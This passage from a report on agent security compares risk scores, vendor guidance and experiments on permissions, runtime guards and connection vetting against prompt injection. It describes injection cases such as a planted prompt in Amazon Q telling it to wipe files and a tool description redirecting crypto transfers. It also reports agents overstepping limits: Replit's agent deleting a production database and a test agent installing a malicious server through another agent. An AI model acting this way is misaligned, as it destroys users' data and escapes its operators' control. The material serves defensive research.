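A decision tree would avoid the arithmetic, because the assessor answers a series of questions and arrives at an action instead of a number. OWASP and its partners are drafting one to use alongside the scores, based on a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. For the shop, the questions might be whether strangers can reach the weakness and whether the agent can move money without approval. If both answers are yes, the action might be "fix it this week".

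### Four orders from one organisation

OWASP scored one scenario for each of its ten core risks, and seven were rated Critical. It instructs assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal, so those seven risks tie for first place. A small change in scoring can also move a risk into a different band. The example about tampering with an agent's memory scores 8.9, which is High, but it would have scored 9.1, which is Critical, if the assessor had given the agent's tools 1.0 instead of 0.5.

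The scores depend heavily on the scenario. Goal manipulation ranks last at 7.1 because, in that example, an attacker only gets inaccurate answers from an assistant that has no tools. The tool misuse example, which scores 9.9, also begins with injected instructions, but that agent can generate code on internal systems.

OWASP has also ranked these risks in three other ways. Its core list puts them in order of severity as experts assessed it. In December 2025 it surveyed the project's contributors. A separate publication, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, draws largely on the same risks and numbers them differently again. Five of the risks show how far the orders diverge:

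| Risk | Core list | Worked score | Contributor survey | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1st | 9.9 (2nd) | Upper middle | 2nd |
| Access control violation | 2nd | 9.7 (joint 3rd) | 1st | 3rd |
| Cascading failures | 3rd | 9.4 (5th) | Near the bottom | 8th |
| Supply chain | 8th | 9.7 (joint 3rd) | Middle | 4th |
| Goal manipulation | 10th | 7.1 (last) | Top three | 1st |

Goal manipulation, the risk closest to prompt injection, ranks last in two of the four lists and first in one, partly because the experts scored the risks so similarly. In the survey, the average scores for all ten risks covered only 31% of the available range, so small differences of opinion could reorder them. Access control and tool misuse rank fairly high in all four lists, which mildly supports working on permissions early. The support is only mild because the lists come from overlapping groups of people,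 and OWASP itself warns against treating the Top 10 as independent confirmation.

### The Top 10, sorted by control family

The Top 10 lists risks, and a team still has to work out which controls would help. The table matches each entry to this report's families of controls. The matching is a judgement, and OWASP doesn't use these families.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Most useful family | Also useful |
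|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Someone redirects the agent to a different aim | Runtime controls | Permissions |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Permissions | Runtime controls |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it shouldn't have | Permissions | Runtime controls |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A server, skill or library is malicious or flawed | Connection vetting | Permissions |
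| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code nobody intended | Runtime controls | Permissions |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile text stays in the agent's memory | Runtime controls | Connection vetting |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone reads or forges messages between agents | None fits well | Runtime controls |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Runtime controls | Permissions |
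| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | A person trusts an agent that misleads them | None fits well | Permissions |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent pursues aims its owner never set | Permissions | Runtime controls |

Runtime controls come first in four rows, permissions in three and vetting in one. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the controls, because the entries differ in how often they happen and how much harm they do. The counts also depend on how the list is divided. Splitting "supply chain" into servers, skills and libraries would triple the count for vetting without changing any risk.

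Two entries fall outside the three families. One covers encryption and proof of identity between agents, which are ordinary network security and which the shop's single agent doesn't need. The other, on human trust, matters more to the shop because its approver relies partly on the agent's own account of each refund.

### Controls graded by how basic they are

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) grades controls as well as risks. Its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

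A developer first lists what the agent can do, such as carrying out business transactions, searching the internet or running code. A register lists the risks of each ability. The developer rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and the organisation sets a minimum for each rating. Only risks that reach both minimums require controls. For an imaginary research assistant, Khoo and colleagues start with 38 risks and set the minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Ten risks remain, and these require 17 controls.

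Every control has a level. Level 0 controls are fundamental and the team must adopt them. It should adopt Level 1 controls or adapt them sensibly, and Level 2 controls are good practice for high-risk systems. The examples here come from the framework's draft register, regrouped by family:

| Family | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give access tokens the narrowest scope that works | Withhold write access unless strictly necessary | Withhold personal and sensitive data unless strictly required |
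| Runtime controls | Have a person confirm high-impact or irreversible tool actions | Let the agent propose transactions and a separate controller execute them | Run fraud detection on proposed transactions |
| Connection vetting | Test new MCP servers in a sandbox and use only verified developers | Use servers that check credentials on every request | Use servers whose authorisation system asks for consent for each client |

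All three families have Level 0 controls, so on this view the engineer should do the basic part of each family before deciding where more work is worthwhile.

The exact grades are harder to defend. Confirming high-impact tool actions with a person is Level 0, but a nearly identical entry, human approval for high-impact actions, is Level 1. Keeping sensitive data away from the agent is only Level 2, although it would have stopped the leak in the Supabase demonstration. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

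### Short tests for a proposed agent

A security chief with forty requests on her desk may want something quicker. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, sets out four questions that Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer, asks about each proposed use of an agent:

- What untrusted content does it take in?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- What is the blast radius if it goes wrong, counting both how much it affects and how badly?
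- Can the security team see what it does and tell its actions from a user's?

The refund agent does poorly on the first three questions. It reads whatever customers write, moves money under the shop's identity, and could affect the entire payment account if it has a full-access key. The fourth answer depends on the shop's logs. Clinton's general rule is to grant only the abilities the task requires, then start with a small group of users and expand while watching the records.

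He also says that an agent that takes in no untrusted content has almost no agent-specific risk and a team can approve it quickly. That seems to understate the risk. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with no attacker involved, and Clinton himself describes an internal agent that began doing new things after a model upgrade. A team would catch such a case with the third question, provided it doesn't stop at the first.

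Clinton describes several controls and calls an allowlist of outbound addresses the strongest against prompt injection. An attacker who controls an agent still needs to get the data out, and an allowlist limits the agent to destinations the organisation has chosen. This works well against an instruction to upload logs to an unknown address. It would not have stopped the Supabase leak, where the agent wrote the data into a field the attacker could already see, and it does not stop a fraudulent refund. The shop's agent also has to email customers, any of whom could be the attacker. For email, Clinton suggests letting an agent that reads untrusted material write drafts but not send them without review.

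OpenAI's guide from August 2026 adds two measures to the blast radius. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can get at. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above $100. An agent could still pay 500 refunds of $99 each, or $49,500, without triggering the rule, so the shop needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each refund. Asking what the agent can complete, rather than what a single call can do, makes this gap easier to spot.

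The guide's seven first actions are, in order, to inventory agents, rank them by potential impact, carry out a review before any expansion, limit agents' authority and independently check sensitive actions, test with malicious instructions, reassess after major changes, and plan how to stop an agent. Permissions first appear in the fourth item. Vetting tool connections has no item of its own, although elsewhere OpenAI tells organisations to treat every connection as a grant of new abilities and to test connections in combination. For example, a connector that reads sensitive records and another that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they create a way to leak the records.

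### Denying every call by default

Guidance from September 2026 calls "default-deny" at the tool call the most critical pattern for securing agents. Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, wrote it with three other AWS specialists. Help Net Security reported their advice in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

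Under default-deny, a policy engine outside the model checks each call and blocks it unless a rule permits it. The shop could write rules that let the agent look up a customer and that customer's payments, and refund one of those payments up to the amount paid. If an injected instruction caused the agent to attempt a payout, the engine would block the call, even if nobody had thought about payouts when writing the rules. A list of forbidden actions would block the payout only if someone had thought to include it.

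The rules have to check the arguments of each call, because Stripe's write tool can do much more than issue refunds. Even then, default-deny will allow an undeserved refund if it fits the rules. An attacker who gets around the engine can still do whatever the key allows.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend narrowing permissions. An agent working for a customer shouldn't be able to fetch any record that the customer couldn't see through the normal app. The search should apply the customer's permissions before any results reach the model, because someone can get the model to ignore a prompt instruction to keep records private.

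According to Help Net Security, the guidance tells teams to collect at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect abnormal behaviour. A rule against payouts, by contrast, works from the first day. A new agent therefore needs some preventive limits before monitoring can be much help, though the shop should start collecting the data immediately.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

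Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns an idea much like Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a limit. As a writer from the security company Sophos explains it in SC Media, an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. The third property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta, which is a way to send information out. For example, issuing a refund changes something outside the agent even if no data leaves.

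The refund agent has all three properties and can't do its job without them. The shop could split the work between two agents. One would read the ticket and fill in a short form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The other would see only the form and handle the payment. An attacker could still influence what goes on the form, but couldn't give the second agent a paragraph of instructions. The Sophos author concedes that the abilities people most want from agents usually involve all three, so for many agents the rule identifies a danger but offers no easy fix.

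The agent-security vendor Noma objects that the rule misses destructive actions. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* describes two cases from Noma's report. In one, from July 2025, a hacker used a code contribution to insert a prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling it to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources. Security Boulevard counts only two of the three properties, since the attack would not have sent any data out. That count is doubtful, because the prompt came from an outsider, deleting files is a change, and an agent that can delete a company's cloud resources surely has access to sensitive systems. If so, the rule would have flagged the agent.

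The other case, Replit's, is much stronger. It involved no attacker and no hostile input, so an agent like Replit's could pass the rule and still delete a production database. The rule is meant to limit the harm from prompt injection, so this doesn't mean it failed. But a team that used it as its only test would ignore the agent's own errors, which account for $54,000 of the $177,000 in the shop's invented example. Clinton suggests that anyone worried about an agent deleting the production database remove the delete action from its list of tools, but warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line might find another route.

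### What comes first, and who is advising

| Source | What it emphasises first | Control family | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Limiting autonomy, tools and memory when the agent's features drive the score | Permissions and runtime | A non-profit, with many contributors from security vendors |
| Khoo and colleagues | Level 0 controls | All three | A government agency and a university |
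| Clinton | An outbound allowlist, against prompt injection | Runtime | Anthropic, which sells agents with such an allowlist |
| OpenAI | An inventory, then potential impact | None yet | A seller of models and agents |
| Help Net Security, on SANS and AWS | Default-deny at the tool call | Runtime | A training organisation and a seller of cloud security services |
| SC Media | Containment outside the model | Mostly runtime | An author at Sophos, a security vendor |
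| Security Boulevard, on Noma | Limiting abilities, autonomy and permissions together | All three | A vendor of agent security |

The sources agree most clearly that instructions to the model don't count as a control. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence, and Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control". This agreement deserves some weight because companies that sell models have a commercial reason to promote the model's own good judgement. The sources also broadly agree that agents should have little authority and that a person should approve actions with serious consequences.

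The sources differ on where to place the main barrier. Clinton stresses controlling what leaves the agent's environment, while the AWS and SANS guidance focuses on the tool call. OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment limit would belong in the payment system. These disagreements partly reflect differences between agents. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands has many ways to reach the internet, so an outbound allowlist matters a great deal. A refund agent's potential damage comes mostly through one payment service, so controls on the tool call and the payment key matter more.

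Several of the recommendations also match what the recommender sells. Clinton explains each control by describing how Anthropic's product Claude Cowork provides it, although he admits that the product's activity doesn't yet appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. The match is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell the control, but it doesn't make the advice wrong, since a company may build a control because it works.

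The sources also aren't independent of one another, so agreement among seven of them may reflect two or three separate opinions. Clinton sits on the review board for AIVSS, whose founding members include employees of Noma and AWS, and OpenAI cites OWASP's Top 10.

Vetting gets the least attention as a first step, and none of the seven lists ranks it at the top. In the shop's invented example, it saves the most per dollar. That doesn't conflict with the lists, which rank by seriousness or importance and mostly leave out price.

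Official guidance from the United States doesn't establish which controls to put first. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the national standards agency, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. OWASP aligned AIVSS with them. Khoo and colleagues note that the framework sets out principles but doesn't examine specific technical measures. For agents, OpenAI refers readers to NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and to a summary of public responses on agent security by CAISI, the agency's centre for AI standards. Such a summary can show what people in the field worry about, but it isn't a ranked list of controls. The Singapore framework comes closer to a ranked list, but it is still a draft without an evaluation.

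### The case against scores, and a partial defence

The best-known criticism of this kind of ranking is risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, impact along the other and a rating in each cell. The ratings are ordinal, meaning a 4 is higher than a 3 but nobody knows by how much. Multiplying or adding them can therefore put risks in the wrong order.

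A risk matrix can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose likelihood 4 means between one loss in ten years and one a year, likelihood 5 means more than one a year, and impact 4 means a loss between $100,000 and $1 million. One risk causes 0.9 losses a year at $900,000 each, or $810,000 a year, and scores 4 × 4 = 16. Another causes 1.1 losses a year at $110,000 each, or $121,000 a year, and scores 5 × 4 = 20. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, although the first costs more than six times as much a year.

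Risks with the same score can differ even more. In the 4 × 4 cell, which includes the shop's prompt injection path at $96,000 a year, yearly losses can range from $10,000 to $1 million.

Cox found that matrices do worst, and can do worse than chance, when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are severe. The shop's risks fit that pattern. Its agent makes nearly three errors a year that cost $20,000 each, while a compromised connection causes a $500,000 loss about once in 18 years. Under the minimum scores that Khoo and colleagues use for their research assistant, the compromised connection would probably be excluded, since something that happens once in 18 years is unlikely to score 4 out of 5 for likelihood. The shop would then see no reason to vet connections for this risk, although vetting would pay for itself by preventing those losses alone.

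AIVSS has a related problem. OWASP tells assessors not to average the final scores because they are ordinal, but the formula produces them by adding ten ordinal numbers. The sum gives as much weight to a plain-language interface, which nearly every agent has, as to the ability to move money without supervision.

Supporters of simple methods can reply that the alternative is usually no method at all. Khoo and colleagues argue that assessing every agent in depth is unsustainable, and that standard forms let a central team compare many agents and check the developers' answers. A written score also gives the next assessor something to challenge. OWASP itself describes its scores as only one of many inputs to a decision.

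The reply is convincing for deciding which agents to examine first. If a company with two hundred agents examines them in slightly the wrong order, it gets to some of them a few weeks late. The reply is less convincing for deciding which controls to buy, because scores leave out what the controls cost and where they overlap.

It also depends on the coarse method being repeatable, which a team can check in an afternoon by having two colleagues score the same agent separately and compare their answers. They should include two risks whose order the company already knows from its own losses. If they disagree about the bands, or both rank those two risks in the wrong order, the company shouldn't use the scores to decide how to spend its budget.

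## Controlled experiments on each family of controls

Expert scores record what specialists expect a control to do. An experiment can test that expectation by giving the same agent the same tasks with the control off and then on. The most useful results for ranking controls are how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, and how much delay or expense the control adds. Each experiment estimates one number in the loss formula, such as the chance that the agent has the authority to take a harmful action.

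Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. The tasks cover banking, workplace chat on Slack, travel booking and general office work. An attack run pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to somebody else. The benchmark scores the attack by the agent's tool calls and the resulting state, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker achieves the goal.

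### How often current models follow injected instructions

Other defences against prompt injection are less useful if the model rarely follows injected instructions. Some developers publish the success rates of these attacks in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and between 20.0% and 43.9% for the three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The security firm Gray Swan built the test, but Anthropic published the comparison, which includes its own models.

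A single attempt against Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 variant, succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Attempts probably always fail on some test cases and soon succeed on others. Attacks on an agent with a weak spot could therefore succeed much more often than the average for its model.

The invented shop example assumed that the model follows 5% of injections. With Opus 5, the average success rate per attempt must be between 0.13% (a fifteenth of 2.0%) and 2.0%. At 2.0%, narrowing permissions is still the shop's best purchase, with a net gain of $19,600. At 0.13%, only vetting pays for itself. Vetting becomes the best purchase below about 1.6%, so the shop can't choose between the two from the system card alone.

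The success rate of prompt injection also depends on what the agent is doing. In February, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap, with low rates for attacks typed into a chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

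Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios are typical, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Willison (2026), commenting on some 6,000 failed public attempts, still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

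### Permissions: Progent, a payment gateway and AgentBound

Most of the permission experiments restrict an agent with software that sits between it and its tools, which is a runtime control by the switch-off test given earlier. They still count as permission experiments because they vary what the agent is allowed to do, and a credential with fewer permissions could enforce some of the same limits.

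*Progent* (2025) applies rules to each of the agent's tools. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions and specifies what happens when it blocks a call. A person can write the rules, or a language model can draft them for each request and update them as the agent works. Automatic updates introduce a weakness because a malicious tool result may cause the model to relax the rules. Progent's guarantees also depend on the rules being complete and correct, and the rules don't cover harm done through the agent's written answers.

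*guardscope* (2026) identifies Progent as the only monitor of this kind that researchers have publicly tested against an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defence. Progent withstood the attack on AgentDojo, but the test used a single attack template.

Permissions can block legitimate work, as a small test of a payment gateway shows. *aiAuthZ* (2026) used AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models and 20 pairs of task and attack in each condition. The attacks failed against both models even without a defence, so the gateway had nothing to prevent. But its strict list of allowed payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. A refund agent regularly pays new people, so the shop should tie each refund to an existing payment instead of keeping a list of payees.

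The result doesn't show that permissions are useless with modern models. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attack cases against each of four models in each of two agent designs. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average in one design and 79.05% in the other, and the rate for GPT-5 exceeded 90% in one of them. These attacks were more carefully crafted, and the study included no permission control.

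*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits MCP servers rather than the agent. It gives each server a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses. The server then runs in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access.

In tests on 14 hostile or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight, blocked some of the attack routes of a ninth, and failed against five. It blocked a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, because that address wasn't on the approved list. It couldn't block a time server whose description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through a permitted service. AgentBound would have the same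 problem with the Postmark server.

In the researchers' measurements, AgentBound added little delay, between about 90 and 430 milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards. Two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand in 16 hours, or 20 minutes per server. Using a language model to generate two versions of the manifest for each of 296 servers cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per version.

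The accuracy of the generated manifests is less certain than their 80.9% acceptance rate suggests. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, but 74% didn't reply, and the rate is based on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. A comparison with the 48 handwritten manifests is more informative. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions about access, and in 23 of the 29 disagreements the generated manifest had left out a permission. A missing permission is more likely to break a server than to expose the company, but the study measured delay but not how many tasks agents still completed.

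### Runtime controls: guards, separated plans and sandboxes

In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) test a guard that checks every action before it happens. The guard translates each tool call into a standard form that records the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the material that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises the action. A web page that suggests an email address therefore can't authorise the agent to write to it. For sensitive actions, the guard also estimates the risk, and it keeps a history to catch combinations such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server.

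The experiment used two benchmarks and four models. AgentTrap has 91 attacks delivered through skills and their helper files, plus 50 harmless tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the guard cut successful attacks from 36.3% to 5.5%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 88% to 84%. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks that use MCP tools. On this benchmark, the guard cut successful attacks on Sonnet from 7% to 1%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 90% to 72%.

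Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, AIRGuard removed between 33% and 89% of successful attacks. The shop example used a figure of 50%, and runtime controls there would have to stop about 85% of the attacks left after narrowing permissions to pay for themselves. Several of AIRGuard's results reach or approach 85%, but Qin and colleagues didn't narrow permissions first, so narrower permissions would also have stopped some of the attacks that AIRGuard stopped.

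Lost tasks can offset much of the saving. If an agent handles 10,000 tickets a year and a person finishes each blocked ticket at a cost of $10, the drops of 11 to 18 percentage points on DTAP-150 would cost $11,000 to $18,000 a year. That is up to nearly half of the $38,500 net gain that the shop expected from runtime controls alone.

The same study tested whether instructions could replace the guard. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, putting the guard's policy in the prompt reduced successful attacks from 22% to 17% without reducing task completion. Enforcing the policy in software reduced successful attacks to 4%, but task completion fell from 86% to 75%. This supports the advice to treat instructions as a weak defence.

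Some details make the results harder to interpret. In one case, the guard stopped an attack by not letting the agent run any script, and the agent reported that it couldn't complete the task. In another, the scoring counted an attack as successful against a rival defence, although the log showed that the model had refused and made no tool calls. On AgentTrap with GPT-5.4-mini, both rival defences scored worse than no defence at all. They may have backfired, or 91 cases may be too few to measure the difference.

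A control's effect can also vary greatly between models. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested 27 AgentDojo attack goals with and without an enforcement layer. The layer cut the attack success rate from 47.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku together, but only from 76.8% to 47.3% for Grok-4. On the researchers' own tasks, Grok-4's rate with the layer was 0.9%.

CaMeL, from 2025, redesigns the agent so that untrusted text can't alter its plan. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model reads untrusted material but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. An injected instruction can't add a step, and if it changes a value, such as a recipient's address, the policy can block the call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*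 (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

Security controls reduced task completion much more in a later system with a similar design. In *SPA* (2026), the agent also plans before it reads untrusted data. With planning alone, 4 of 949 attack runs succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of its tasks. Adding strict tracking of untrusted data reduced successful attacks to zero, but it also lowered task completion by 24 percentage points, to 29.0%.

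Most of the loss came from a rule against using untrusted tool output in more sensitive calls. A refund agent has to use such output, since the order number and the reason come from the customer. The shop would need a narrow exception, such as accepting an order number only if it matches one of the customer's own purchases.

Sandboxes limit the damage after the model has gone along with an attack. Bühler and colleagues built a server that tries to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but not send it. Blocking access to the file as well stopped it from reading the key. An outbound allowlist alone would be weaker than blocking the network, because the attacker might be able to use one of the permitted addresses.

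### Connection vetting: scanners and filters

Vetting tools are harder to compare with the other controls because most tests measure how many bad servers or skills a scanner catches and how many good ones it flags, rather than how much harm it prevents. The catch rate can help estimate how much vetting reduces attempts in the loss formula, but only if somebody acts on the warnings.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, now called SandScope, that runs a server before anyone connects it to an agent. The scanner plants marked fake secrets in files and settings, calls the server's tools, and searches the replies for the marks. If a mark appears in a reply, the server can pass that kind of secret to the model.

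In a controlled test of 30 programs, SandScope caught 16 of the 18 it should have flagged and raised no false alarms on the other 12. The two it missed were built to contact an attacker's server without showing this in their output, which is worrying for cases like Postmark.

Real servers were harder to test. The researchers tried to run 91 and succeeded with 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. A team should treat a failed scan as no result rather than as a pass. A typical successful scan took 3.2 seconds. In a deeper test, 33 of the 35 ran again, and 12 of them passed marked data to the model. Some of those 12 may be harmless, because the test also counts servers that repeat an invalid request in an error message.

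Scanners for skills give very different results in different tests. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced SkillFortify and reported that it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills (92.6%) and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. In the independent *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it caught 55.3% of malicious skills and flagged 42.1% of harmless ones. The first test used harmless skills generated to contain nothing malicious, while real ones often run programs and use the network, which makes them look more suspicious.

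On the same benchmark, a local version of Cisco's scanner caught only 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner with a different decision rule and on different skills. There, the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. YARA, a general pattern-matching tool, also caught 73 malicious skills but flagged 49 harmless ones.

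False alarms matter because most skills are presumably harmless. Suppose a company checks 1,000 skills, of which 20 are malicious. SkillFortify would catch 11 of them at its independently measured rates, and would flag 413 harmless skills. Reviewing those for ten minutes each would take almost 70 hours, most of the engineer's two weeks. *SkillGate* reports a catch rate of 76.9% and false alarms on 1.13% of 1,500 harmless files. At those rates, the company would catch 15 malicious skills and have only 11 false alarms. But these are the developers' own figures, and SkillFortify did much worse when somebody else tested it than in its developers' tests.

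A scanner's results also depend on the language model inside it. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) ran one scanner with different models on a benchmark of 5,520 cases, and the results, particularly false alarms, varied between models. Adding a second scanner doesn't settle doubtful cases. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings in a public skill registry, and they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%.

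Filters that look for injected instructions in incoming text also belong to this family, even though they run while the agent works. *Kairos* (2026) tested one on AgentDojo with the older model GPT-4.1. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 9.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 82.7% to 40.1%. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, slightly raised the attack success rate to 49.2%.

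*AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar drop in task completion with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Fewer than 10% of the standard attacks succeeded without any defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### Several controls on the same agents

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) comes closest to comparing all three families in one setting. Gore ran 23 tests on two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, first without extra controls and then with four: a sandbox, a skill scanner, a ban on deleting files and a filter for harmful content. Each test scored 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a mixed result and 0 for a failure.

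Claude Code's total rose from 60.9% to 87.0%, and Codex's from 45.7% to 69.6%. Converted from percentages into points, the gains were:

| Control | Tests | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill scanner | 6 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Sandbox | 6 | +2.5 | +2 |
| Ban on deleting files | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Content filter | 9 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers don't rank the controls. Gore designed the tests to check whether each control works at all, and some just ask the agent to do something the control forbids. The ban on deleting files had only two tests, so its rise from 50% to 100% in Claude Code came from a single test. The scoring also favours the skill scanner. An agent that reads a malicious skill and rejects it gets half a point, because the text has already reached the model, but it can get a full point if the scanner rejects the skill first.

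The study is more useful for showing how controls interfere with one another. The content filter flagged the skill scanner as a prompt injection and broke it, so Gore had to turn the filter off except when testing the filter itself. He also couldn't get the sandbox's network filter to work alongside a similar feature in Codex. Skill scanning tests took between 1 minute 49 seconds and 8 minutes 13 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without the scanner. That delay may be acceptable for installing a skill once, but not for every ticket.

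He then built three of the controls, but not the filter, into a third agent, and its score rose from 52.3% to 78.3%. Before adding them, he had asked this agent to install a malicious MCP server. It had no built-in way to do that, so it searched the computer, found Claude Code and installed the server there. No test had anticipated this behavior, but a sandbox that restricts which folders an agent can change could have prevented it.

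### The results side by side

| Family | Control and test | Harm, without → with control | Ordinary tasks, delay or cost | Number in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Models alone, Gray Swan test | 2.0% (Opus 5) to 43.9% (GPT-5.6 Luna) within 15 attempts | – | Model goes along |
| Permissions | Progent, AgentDojo | Held against one adaptive template | Needs complete, correct rules | Permitted |
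| Permissions | *aiAuthZ*, 20 banking pairs, two models | 0% → 0% | Tasks 100% → 80% | Permitted |
| Permissions | AgentBound, 14 servers | Stopped 8, and 1 in part | Under 1 ms per operation | Permitted |
| Runtime | AIRGuard, AgentTrap, four models | 13.2–63.7% → 3.3–9.9% | Tasks 88–94% → 84–94% | Not stopped |
| Runtime | AIRGuard, DTAP-150, four models | 7–27% → 1–6% | Tasks 86–94% → 72–78% | Not stopped |
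| Runtime | Enforcement layer, AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 47.3% → 2.5% | – | Not stopped |
| Runtime | Same layer, Grok-4 | 76.8% → 47.3% | – | Not stopped |
| Runtime | CaMeL, AgentDojo | Nearly all attacks eliminated | Comparable completion | Not stopped |
| Runtime | *SPA*, data tracking added to planning, 949 runs | 0.4% → 0% | Tasks 53.0% → 29.0% | Not stopped |
| Vetting | SandScope, 30 programs | Caught 16 of 18 | No false alarms; 3.2 seconds for a typical real server | Attempts |
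| Vetting | SkillFortify, independent test | Caught 55.3% | False alarms 42.1% | Attempts |
| Vetting | *SkillGate*, developers' test | Caught 76.9% | False alarms 1.13% | Attempts |
| Vetting | Injection filter, AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 9.5% | Tasks 82.7% → 40.1% | Attempts |
| Several | Gore, 23 tests, Claude Code | Test score 60.9% → 87.0% | Skill scans of roughly 2 to 8 minutes | Several at once |

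The sizes of the improvements in this table aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks and tasks. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* made no improvement because the attacks in its test already failed without it, while the enforcement layer looks excellent partly because nearly half of the attacks in its test succeeded without it. With the same control on Grok-4, the attack success rate was 0.9% or 47.3%, depending on the tasks. Using the same benchmark only partly solves this, because papers can select different attacks from it. *SPA* used 949 AgentDojo attack runs, but for its main security test *Bounded Agents* (2026) kept only the 609 that include a harmful tool call.

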